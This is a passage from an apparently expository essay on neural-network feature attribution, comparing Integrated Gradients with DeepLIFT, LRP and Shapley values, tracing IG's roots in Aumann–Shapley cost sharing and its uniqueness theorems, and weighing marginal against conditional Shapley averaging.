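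$g$ differs only in subtracting the 1 before the inner ReLU instead of after it. This makes no difference when $x_1$ is at least 1. When $x_1$ is below 1, the input to the outer ReLU is 0 or negative in both networks, so both return 0. The two networks therefore compute the same function.

The paper compares IG with LRP and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT records how much each unit changes between the baseline and the input, and uses ratios of those changes instead of gradients. The input is (3, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

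| Method | Scores for $f$ | Scores for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

Every pair sums to 1, which is the change in output, so checking completeness would not reveal the discrepancy.

The IG scores follow from the straight path, where the inputs are $(3\alpha, \alpha)$. Both networks return 0 until $\alpha = 1/2$ and $2\alpha - 1$ after that. In the second half of the path, the partial derivatives are 1 for the first input and −1 for the second, so the scores are $3 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5$ and $1 \times (-\tfrac12) = -0.5$.

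DeepLIFT multiplies each inner unit's signed contribution to the change in the outer ReLU's input by the ratio of the outer ReLU's output change to its input change. In $f$, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/2. The inner units change by 3 and 1, and the second is subtracted, so the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1. The inner units change by 2 and 1, so the scores are 2 and −1. LRP gets the same scores by dividing the output of 1 in proportion to the contributions at the outer ReLU, which are 3 and −1 in $f$ (leaving out the constant) and 2 and −1 in $g$.

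Gradients avoid this problem because they obey the chain rule. Multiplying the slopes of successive steps gives the slope of the whole function, however it is divided into steps. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the failure of DeepLIFT and LRP to the lack of such a rule for ratios of finite changes. But their formula has a single intermediate quantity, and in that case the rule does hold, because the change in that quantity cancels. The problem arises when a unit combines several inputs that have changed. If $x_2$ stays at 0, DeepLIFT gives $x_1$ the same score of 2 in both networks.

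### Should the internal steps matter?

People ordinarily assign credit or blame for an outcome without referring to implementation, and Sundararajan and colleagues think attribution should work the same way. They also argue that an explanation should not depend on which parameter values training happens to reach, since a network with more parameters than it needs can represent one function with many different values, and the random starting point may decide among them. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) makes the same case for scores that measure interactions between features. It criticizes an earlier method that reads interactions off a network's first layer, because networks that compute the same function can have very different first layers.

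Engineers also rewrite networks on purpose. Many image models contain a convolution followed by batch normalization, which rescales the result. Both steps are linear in a trained model, so engineers can merge them without changing any output. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) gives this pair of layers as a case in which LRP and similar methods violate implementation invariance. According to the paper, this happens because these methods trace how messages pass through the network, which depends on its structure by design. The paper proposes rewriting every network in a standard form before computing the scores. This removes the score differences that the standard form covers, but other networks that compute the same function can still get different scores.

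The objection to the axiom is that it discards information about which internal steps a network takes, as with the two ways of computing $x_1x_2$ described earlier. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation reproduces the model's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate values also match the model's activations layer by layer. They require the second, which IG cannot meet. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) similarly notes that two reasoning processes can give their inputs similar relevance but perform completely different operations on them.

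*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* identifies, but does not defend, a "model assumption" in much of the literature that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is false in general, and the two ways of computing $x_1x_2$ are a counterexample. If it were true, a method that gave different explanations for two models with the same predictions would have to be unfaithful to at least one of them, and implementation invariance would follow.

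A better reply is that attribution concerns only the function a model computes. Suppose two lending models make the same decision about every possible applicant. An applicant rejected by both who asks which parts of the application counted should surely get the same answer for each model. Differences in the models' internal steps don't help predict their current behavior, which is identical. Those differences can matter if someone edits the networks or trains them further, since the same adjustment can change the two networks in different ways.

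This defence succeeds, but it limits what IG can be evidence for. A network that memorized a table of moves and one that searches several moves ahead would get identical scores if they returned the same output for every input. Claims that an agent plans therefore need evidence about its internal computation, or behavioural tests that a memorized table would fail.

A similar gap affects scientists who use a network to study nature. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a researcher who has a model that predicts a phenomenon perfectly and an explanation that correctly describes the model. The researcher could have both even if the model's internal structure doesn't match the phenomenon's.

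The axiom is easy to satisfy. Any method that looks only at inputs and outputs satisfies it automatically, as *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* observes, and so would a method that gave every feature a score of 0.

### Equality at every point

Two networks count as the same function only if they agree on every input, including inputs that never occur. Testing on data can't establish that. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes a test of implementation invariance by Tseng and colleagues, who trained a model from several random starting points and measured how much the important features overlapped. But such training runs usually produce different functions, even when their accuracy is the same. Little overlap might mean that the attribution method is unstable, or that the models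 rely on different features.

The axiom doesn't cover a change in how the inputs are encoded, either. Suppose one network computes $x_1x_2$, and another receives every feature with 1 added to it and computes $(z_1 - 1)(z_2 - 1)$, so both give the same output for the same object. With a baseline of (0, 0) for both, IG scores the object (1, 1) as 1/2 and 1/2 in the first network, and as 0 and 0 in the second, where the object is encoded as (2, 2). *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) counts this as a failing of IG that plain gradients do not share. Moving the second baseline to (1, 1) restores the original scores, so the discrepancy comes from using zero as the baseline in both encodings.

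The requirement of equality everywhere matters most when the features can only be 0 or 1. The functions $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ agree on all four such inputs. They return 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three. Nobody who could only supply real inputs would ever find a difference between them. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives these scores at (1, 1):

| Function | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
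|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | 2/3 | 1/3 |

IG does not violate the axiom here, because the two functions differ between the endpoints of the path. At the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), the first returns 0.25 and the second 0.125. IG takes its gradients from these intermediate points, so the model's behaviour there determines how IG splits the credit.

The split can be much more extreme than two to one. The function $x_1(1 - x_1)x_2$ is 0 on all four inputs that can occur, so adding any multiple of it to $x_1x_2$ does not change the model's correct answers. It equals $x_1x_2 - x_1^2x_2$, so by linearity its IG scores are the differences between the rows of the table, −1/6 and 1/6. Adding 30 times this function to $x_1x_2$ gives scores of −4.5 and 5.5, which still sum to 1, as completeness requires.

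Language models have inputs of this kind. One can write a token as a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary, and the blends along the path generally don't match any token. A chess program may similarly describe each square with twelve numbers, one for each kind of piece, where at most one number is 1 and the rest are 0. Halfway between an empty board and a real position, each occupied square has a 0.5 where the real position has a 1.

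Training doesn't directly constrain what a model does at such points. Sarpong and Commey make this criticism of any path that leaves the region where the data lie. Two chess policy networks could therefore assign the same probability to every move in every legal position and still get different IG scores for the same move. A change in scores after retraining doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has started to rely on different pieces.

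Occlusion and the Shapley value avoid the intermediate points because, with the same baseline of zeros, they evaluate only inputs made of 0s and 1s. Each method therefore gives the same attributions for $x_1x_2$ as for $x_1^2x_2$, and the Shapley value gives each feature half in both. In chess, though, some of those inputs would be positions that can't arise in a game, such as a board with no king.

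## Whether the axioms single out one method

IG satisfies all six axioms, but that would be a weak reason to choose it if many other methods did too. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that IG is the only method of its kind that satisfies them. They took part of their argument from economics, where the formula had been used for decades. Other researchers later found two gaps in the argument and closed them by adding axioms, so the case for IG now depends on whether the added axioms suit neural networks.

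### Dividing the cost of a telephone system

The formula goes back to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, about games with so many players that no single one matters. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, says that economists applied the theory to telephone billing in 1978. A telephone system has one total cost and many users, so the problem is how much each user should pay. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, say that Cornell University adopted the method for its internal telephone bills.

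Suppose customers demand quantities $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $F(x)$ is the cost of meeting all the demands. The Aumann–Shapley price of one unit of customer $i$'s service is

$$p_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The price $p_i$ is the average marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) as production grows from zero to full demand, with all quantities in fixed proportion. Customer $i$ pays $x_i p_i$, which equals the IG score with a baseline of zero.

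*On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) describes the same idea for demands in whole units. Each unit counts as a separate player, and its price is its Shapley value, which averages over all orders of arrival. With thousands of units, in nearly every order about half of each customer's units have arrived by the time half of the total has. Production therefore stays close to the straight line, along which all demands grow in fixed proportion.

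For example, suppose the cost is $(x_1 + x_2)^2$ and the demands are 1 and 3, so the total is 16. The marginal cost rises steadily from 0 to 8 along the line and averages 4, so the bills are 4 and 12. Marginal-cost pricing, the economists' version of multiplying the gradient by the input, would charge for every unit at the full-demand marginal cost and collect 32, twice the total cost.

Samet and Tauman listed four axioms that both pricing rules satisfy, and showed that only Aumann–Shapley prices satisfy all four and also make the bills cover the cost exactly. The four axioms alone allow any non-negative weighting of the marginal costs along the line. The weighting by $\alpha$ that Kamalov and colleagues proposed for IG is one of these.

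Cost sharing translates into attribution as follows.

| Cost sharing | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Customer $i$'s demand | Value of feature $i$ |
| Cost of meeting all demands | Output of the model |
| No demand from anyone | Baseline |
| Customer $i$'s bill | Score of feature $i$ |
| Bills add up to the cost | Completeness |

Production can also grow in other ways, for instance by serving one customer in full before starting on the next. Each way is a path from no demand to full demand. A path method follows one such path and charges customers the marginal cost of their own units as production adds them. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that every additive cost-sharing method can be represented as a sum of path methods.

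### The claim of 2017

For a path $\gamma(t)$ that runs from the baseline at $t = 0$ to the input at $t = 1$, the path method gives feature $i$ the score

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\, dt$$

Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims about these methods:

- Path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.
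- IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" does not prove that only path methods satisfy the axioms. It cites Friedman instead and remarks that cost sharing is the attribution problem with the baseline fixed at zero.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that a feature's score can depend on the model only through the slope in that feature. If two differentiable functions have the same slope in $x_i$ everywhere, their difference doesn't depend on $x_i$. The dummy axiom then gives $x_i$ a score of 0 on the difference, so by linearity $x_i$ has the same score in both functions. This argument doesn't determine where to take the slopes or how to weight them.

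The proof of the symmetry claim is easiest to follow with the function $x_1x_2$, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The slope in each feature equals the value of the other. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the score of $x_1$ is therefore the area under the path, and that of $x_2$ is the area above it. Along the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$, for example, the scores are 1/3 and 2/3, although the features play the same role.

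A path that crosses the diagonal could still divide the square into equal areas, so the proof uses a different function for each bent path. The proof assumes a monotone path, meaning no feature moves backwards.

1. Suppose the path leaves the diagonal. Then on some stretch one feature, say $x_1$, is ahead of $x_2$. The two are equal at the start of the stretch, with value $a$, and again at its end, with value $b$.
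2. Take the function that equals $x_1x_2$ while the product is between $a^2$ and $b^2$, and is constant below and above that range. Swapping the features never changes it.
3. Before and after the stretch, this function is constant along the path and adds nothing to either score.
4. On the stretch, the slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is less than $x_1$. So $x_1$ collects less than $(b^2 - a^2)/2$. By the same reasoning, $x_2$ collects more.

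The two scores differ, which violates symmetry preservation. The features must therefore stay equal along the whole path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the path is straight.

### Other paths that preserve symmetry

This proof covers only features that have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. For an input such as (1, 1/2), the path need not be straight.

Lerma and Lucas wrote down a rule that gives a straight path when the values match and a curve when they don't. (Their curve can send a feature backwards, which they did not intend.) Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have a simpler one for features between 0 and 1:

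$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\, t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), both features move as $t$, and each gets half of $x_1x_2$. With an input of (1, 1/2), the first feature moves as $t$ and the second as $\tfrac12 t^{1/4}$. This path gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, while IG gives 0.25 each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried a stronger symmetry axiom that covers features with different values, and found that other paths satisfied it too.

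Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and would keep straight lines unless there is a justification for giving them up. But people use bent paths in practice. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), whose path depends on the model, includes a proof that symmetric features get equal scores if their values stay equal along the path.

### What cost functions have that networks lack

The claim that only path methods satisfy the axioms relies on Friedman's theorem, which assumes smooth cost functions that start at zero and never fall when demand rises, and cost shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, and its features can have negative scores, so the theorem does not cover networks in general.

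Lundstrom and colleagues gave a counterexample with the same function, $x_1x_2$, a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). Along their path, $x_2$ first rises to 1, which leaves the output at 0. Then $x_1$ rises to 1, which raises the output to 1. Finally, $x_2$ returns to 0, which brings the output back to 0. The scores are 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$.

This method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, yet it gives −1 to $x_2$, which has the same value in the input as in the baseline. IG would give both features 0. If the features were telephone customers, $x_2$ would have made no calls but would get a refund at the other customer's expense. Friedman's setting excludes this because bills can't be negative. No average of monotone paths could produce the −1 either.

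Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, so it can't support the 2017 claim if paths with detours also count. Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that, once detours are allowed, the four axioms yield only averages of path methods. The average of two path methods also satisfies the axioms, which is a problem for the 2017 claim whether or not detours are allowed. Sundararajan and colleagues had acknowledged in a remark that averaging allows other methods, including the Shapley value.

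Two uniqueness claims from 2020 contain the same mistake. One was that any method satisfying linearity and one further axiom reduces to cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues responded with a counterexample, a method that satisfies both axioms but gives every change in output the wrong sign.

### The repaired theorems

Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity to rule out the detour. The axiom requires that if the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value, no attribution score is negative. For example, if more income and more savings never lower a credit score, an applicant who has more of both than the baseline can't get a negative attribution score for either.

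The methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The proof uses the fact that a smooth function on a bounded region has a limited downward slope, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing. For example, $-x^2$ decreases between 0 and 1, but adding $2x$ gives $2x - x^2$, which is non-decreasing there. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and by linearity the scores of the added linear function, which are already determined, can be subtracted.

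Samet and Tauman had used essentially the missing axiom in 1982, 35 years before the original IG paper, for cost functions that were allowed to decrease.

The axioms still allow a large family of methods. For the function $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, any two non-negative scores that sum to 1 come from some monotone path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) proved that four sets of further conditions each narrow the family to IG.

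One option is to add affine scale invariance to symmetry preservation. This axiom requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's unit or zero point changes, provided the model, the input and the baseline are all converted. For example, a rise from 68 to 86 degrees Fahrenheit is a rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius. The change is 5/9 as large in Celsius, but the output changes 9/5 as fast per degree, so the IG score is the same.

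The bent path above fails this test. If $x_2$ is a length of half a metre and we measure it in half-metres, the input (1, 1/2) becomes (1, 1) and the function becomes $x_1x_2/2$. The path becomes straight, and the scores change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each. Affine scale invariance lets us rescale any problem, without changing the scores, so that every feature that changes runs from 0 to 1. Symmetry then forces those features to move together, and converting back to the original units gives the straight line.

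This theorem considers only methods that use a single monotone path. The Shapley value satisfies all the other conditions, so only this restriction rules it out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the restriction by saying that a single path requires the least computation, which has little to do with whether the scores are right.

Proportionality needs no such restriction. If the output depends only on the sum of the features, and the baseline is zero, each score must be proportional to the feature's value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's example is investors who put money into a common fund. If the payout depends only on the total invested, each should receive a share in proportion to their investment. (Samet and Tauman's version is a factory where a red car costs as much to make as a blue one, so both must have the same price.)

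People could reasonably disagree about how to divide credit among inputs. Suppose two investors put 1 million and 3 million dollars into a fund that pays one dollar for every dollar invested above a total of 3 million, so it pays out 1 million. IG gives the investors 250,000 and 750,000 dollars, as proportionality requires. The Shapley value gives them 500,000 each, because neither investment would have earned anything without the other.

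Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit of change. Suppose one model adds between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars to a house's price for each extra square metre of floor, and another adds at least 2,000 for each extra square metre of garden. For the same house and baseline, the floor's score per square metre in the first model can't be higher than the garden's in the second. A feature that hasn't changed from its baseline value must score 0. If two features have the same slope everywhere, their scores per unit must be equal, so this axiom includes proportionality as a special case.

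The last theorem assumes IG's rule for products of powers, which splits the credit in proportion to the exponents, and adds a continuity condition. As a smooth function's Taylor polynomials get closer to it, their scores must approach the function's scores. For $e^{x_1x_2}$, the polynomials are $1 + x_1x_2$, then $1 + x_1x_2 + \tfrac12 x_1^2x_2^2$, and so on. The rule splits every term equally between the two features, so they must also share the change in $e^{x_1x_2}$ equally.

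Each column of the table gives one set of conditions that only IG satisfies. The extended form of symmetric monotonicity compares small finite changes instead of slopes, so it also works at kinks.

| Condition | Symmetry | Proportionality | Symmetric monotonicity | Extended symmetric monotonicity | Products of powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Completeness | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
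| Dummy | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Non-decreasing positivity | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Single monotone path | ✓ | | | | |
| Symmetry preservation | ✓ | | | | |
| Affine scale invariance | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Proportionality | | ✓ | | | |
| Symmetric monotonicity | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Rule for products of powers | | | | | ✓ |
| Continuity of Taylor approximations | | | | | ✓ |
| Covers ReLU networks | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |

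Implementation invariance has no row because the paper defines a method as something that acts on the function itself. (The wording of the last theorem omits linearity, but the paper's own table includes it, and the scores of separate terms can't be added up without it.)

For ReLU networks, the theorems apply only where IG is defined, so they don't cover paths that run along a kink. Economists had faced the same problem because real cost functions often have kinks. Haimanko showed that for non-decreasing, piecewise linear costs, five standard axioms select one formula, which averages slopes in random directions around the line. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 1), where IG is undefined, this formula gives each feature half the attribution.

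### What uniqueness is worth

A uniqueness theorem gives a user a reason to prefer IG only if the user accepts the theorem's axioms for the model at hand. Affine scale invariance covers only conversions that multiply by a constant and add a constant, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. It looks like the safest addition because nobody wants an explanation to depend on the temperature scale, but IG's attributions can still change under other conversions. Suppose a model computes the volume of a block with a square base, the input is a block with sides of length 1, and the baseline is a block with sides of length 0. If the features are side length and height, the function is $x_1^2x_2$ and IG gives the base 2/3 of the credit. If base area replaces side length, the function is $x_1x_2$ and the base gets 1/2 of the credit for the same block.

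The Shapley value gives the base 1/2 under both descriptions. Someone convinced by the thermometer argument could reasonably want it to cover side lengths and areas too, and IG would then fail. Analysts choose between such descriptions whenever they decide whether to give a model income or its logarithm.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems at first to make more sense for cost sharing than for machine learning. A better argument for it than the investor example is that, combined with affine scale invariance, it implies that each feature's score in a logistic regression with a zero baseline is proportional to its coefficient times its value. This extends the accepted rule for linear models to the simplest nonlinear ones, and I think many users would want it. The Shapley value doesn't always follow this rule.

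The change of setting also weakens the case for the axioms. A telephone company can ask what it would cost to serve half of everyone's demand, because it could build a system that does so. An input with every feature halved may not correspond to anything real. Bills also have to be fair to the people who pay them, but giving a pixel too much credit is not unfair to anyone.

In one respect, the method is easier to apply to networks than to firms. *Applied cost allocation* reports that economists have recommended Aumann–Shapley prices almost unanimously for decades, but that there have been relatively few empirical applications, partly because someone first has to estimate the cost function. A network's function is already known, and software can compute its gradients.

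Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method. They note that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property, and that the same may be true of attribution. They think the less common axioms indicate the contexts in which IG is preferable, and that other properties may favour other methods in other contexts. Sarpong and Commey, whose 2026 survey covers the new theorems, likewise write that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep.

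IG is easiest to justify when features can vary continuously and share a unit, such as amounts of money invested. The theorems support it much less when features can only be 0 or 1, as with the presence of a word or a chess piece, because they don't show why a chess network's output at intermediate values, such as half a bishop, should matter.

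## Shapley values and other paths from baseline to input

Computing the Shapley value doesn't require fractional inputs such as half a bishop, because each feature switches from its baseline value to its input value in a single step. The effect of a switch can depend on which features have already changed, so the Shapley value is each feature's average effect over all possible orders.

### Switching on one feature at a time

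Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953 to divide what a group of players earns together. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a majority. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time, and the party that gives it a majority gets all the credit. That is always the second party to join, because any two parties have a majority. Each party comes second in a third of the possible orders, so each, even C, has a Shapley value of 1/3.

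In attribution, the players are features. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when the features in the set $S$ have their input values and the others have their baseline values. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly those features come before $i$.

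Each order corresponds to a path. With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle, and the two orders give the two paths along its edges. Each path method credits a feature with the change in output while that feature moves, so the Shapley value is the average of $n!$ path methods. IG follows the diagonal instead. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the name Baseline Shapley for the version with a single baseline. They note that if every feature is cut into many tiny steps and each step is treated as a player, the result approaches IG for smooth functions, as it did for telephone bills.

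The exact calculation requires evaluating the model on $2^n$ inputs, one for each set of switched features, because the order of switching doesn't affect the output for a given set. That is 1,024 inputs for ten features and over a billion for thirty, so programs usually sample some of the orders instead. Even one order takes about $n$ evaluations, which is 10,000 for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, while Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 gradient computations for IG. A gradient takes somewhat more computation than an evaluation but gives the slopes for all the features at once. The sum check doesn't help to decide how many orders to sample, because the scores from a single order already add up exactly.

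The Shapley value has the practical advantage of not needing gradients. Unlike IG, it works on decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

### The smaller of two numbers

The two methods can give very different answers. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight path the features are $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$ and the minimum is always $\alpha$, the first feature. The slope is therefore 1 in $x_1$ and 0 in $x_2$, and IG gives scores of 1 and 0. For the Shapley value there are two orders:

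| Order | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Suppose $x_1$ counts bicycle frames, $x_2$ counts pairs of wheels, and the output is the number of complete bicycles. The argument for IG is that frames are the bottleneck, since adding a frame would make another bicycle and adding a pair of wheels would not. The argument for the Shapley value is that the one frame would be useless without wheels, so both parts are equally necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2017 that preferring either result seemed somewhat subjective.

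Now raise the number of frames from 1 to 4. The output rises to 3, but IG's score for frames falls from 1 to 0, because wheels have become the scarcer part and take all the credit. The Shapley value of frames rises from 1/2 to 3/2. Sundararajan and Najmi discuss an axiom called demand monotonicity that rules out IG's behaviour here. If the output never falls as a feature rises, then raising that feature should not lower its score. (For a similar example with input (5, 1), their paper prints Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. The correct values are 1/2 each.)

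They argue that Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies demand monotonicity along with the axioms the two methods share, and that IG is the only one that satisfies proportionality along with those axioms. Their proof relies on the reduction to cost sharing that Lundstrom and colleagues later refuted, so it can be relied on only for cost-sharing problems.

IG's answer is more informative for deciding which part to buy next, but its 0 does not mean that the wheels were unnecessary. In other cases the gap between the two methods is small. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), IG gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, and the Shapley value gives 170 and 46.

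### Two ways to treat an unknown feature

Most Shapley software averages the model's output over values of the unknown features taken from a dataset, instead of resetting those features to one baseline. There are two ways to compute this average.

Marginal averaging draws the unknown features from the whole dataset, regardless of the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

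Conditional averaging draws them only from cases that match the input on the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

($X$ is a random case from the data, and $\bar S$ is the set of unknown features.) The two agree if the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how far apart they can be otherwise. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. Both features are 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half, so they always match. For the input (1, 1), the values are:

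| Known features | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. With conditional averaging, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ reveals that $x_1 = 1$, which raises the expected output. The marginal Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1/2 and 0, and the conditional ones are 1/4 and 1/4, so conditional averaging gives half the credit to $x_2$, which the function doesn't use.

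Weaker correlations have the same effect on a smaller scale. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, considers a linear model of two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. If the model uses only $x_2$, with coefficient $\beta_2$, the conditional version still gives $x_1$ a score of $\tfrac12 \rho \beta_2 x_1$.

### Which average is right?

The argument began with SHAP, the best-known Shapley method for machine learning. Lundberg and Lee defined it in 2017 with conditional averages, but they approximated these with marginal ones, which are much easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues concluded that SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages, and that researchers who were trying to better estimate the conditional ones were making the method worse.

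Their argument is causal. However income and postcode are related in the world, the numbers entered into a program cause its output. To find the effect of one input, we set it by hand and let the others vary as they normally do, which is exactly marginal averaging. Observing a feature's value is different from setting it, because the observation also gives information about the other features.

Sundararajan and Najmi had already objected that the conditional version breaks the dummy axiom. In their linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had no effect on the output, but all seven got nonzero scores. Sparse data also cause problems. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact measurements, learning any one feature leaves only that patient in the average. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same score. Averaging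 over similar patients avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients must be.

Sundararajan and Najmi also report that the conditional version breaks linearity. Their example doesn't really establish this, because it computes scores for each of two models using only the feature that model contains, then computes scores for their sum using both. If both features are included every time, the scores add up correctly.

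They also counted it as a failure of symmetry that the two features in $x_1 + x_2$ get different scores at (2, 2) if their averages in the data differ. This happens with marginal averaging too. Janzing and colleagues reply, convincingly, that a value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output.

The case for conditional averaging is that marginal averaging fills in one person's unknown features with another person's values. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested the effect of this on artificial data with 20 features. In normal cases, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five were readings of the opposite number. A correct explanation of why a case was an outlier should give those five features the highest scores. The marginal version failed to do so for a quarter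 of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, because mixing features from different cases had itself produced inputs that the model classed as outliers. The conditional version made far fewer errors.

That is good evidence against marginal averaging when features are tightly correlated. But Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their data, while people working with real data have to estimate the distribution.

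They also trained a network to predict income from census data, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex fell to 0, while the conditional scores for the two networks stayed similar. The 0 correctly reflects that the second network had stopped using the sex entry, although the network could get much the same information from other entries. Frye and colleagues see the 0 as a failure to detect bias, but the marginal score measures only whether the network uses the sex entry itself.

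Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional averaging should depend on the purpose. They recommend marginal averaging for a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know about the bank's model, and conditional averaging for a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response, who cares about the patients rather than the model. They tested the gene case with real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated response that depended on 40 of them. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal scores.

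Their loan test is weaker evidence because its design almost guaranteed that the marginal ranking would do better. They changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average value and found that the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. But the model was linear in the log-odds of default, and in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average.

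Rozenfeld later argued that conditional averaging is unsound because it treats correlation as causation. In the example with $f = x_1$, a causal version of the Shapley value would give the whole 1/2 to $x_1$ if $x_1$ caused $x_2$, and to $x_2$ if $x_2$ caused $x_1$. The conditional scores of 1/4 and 1/4 are the average of these two results, although the features can't both cause each other. This is a good argument against reading conditional scores as effects, but it doesn't refute Frye and colleagues, who read them as measures of the information each feature carries.

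As a third option, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses the real causal relations between the features when they are known. *RelShap* (2026) fills in an unknown feature only where a known rule determines it. In a linear model where $x_1$ determines $x_2$, RelShap moves half of $x_2$'s marginal score to $x_1$.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional or marginal Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of a widely used program for tree models default to the marginal version. The marginal version is better for identifying which inputs a model uses, because it never credits an input that the model ignores.

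### Inputs unlike anything in training

Marginal averaging and Baseline Shapley both evaluate the model on mixtures of feature values that may be impossible, such as Rozenfeld's example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. In an image, the mixtures combine patches of the photograph with black pixels or pieces of other photographs. A model's behaviour on these mixtures may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real inputs, as Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017.

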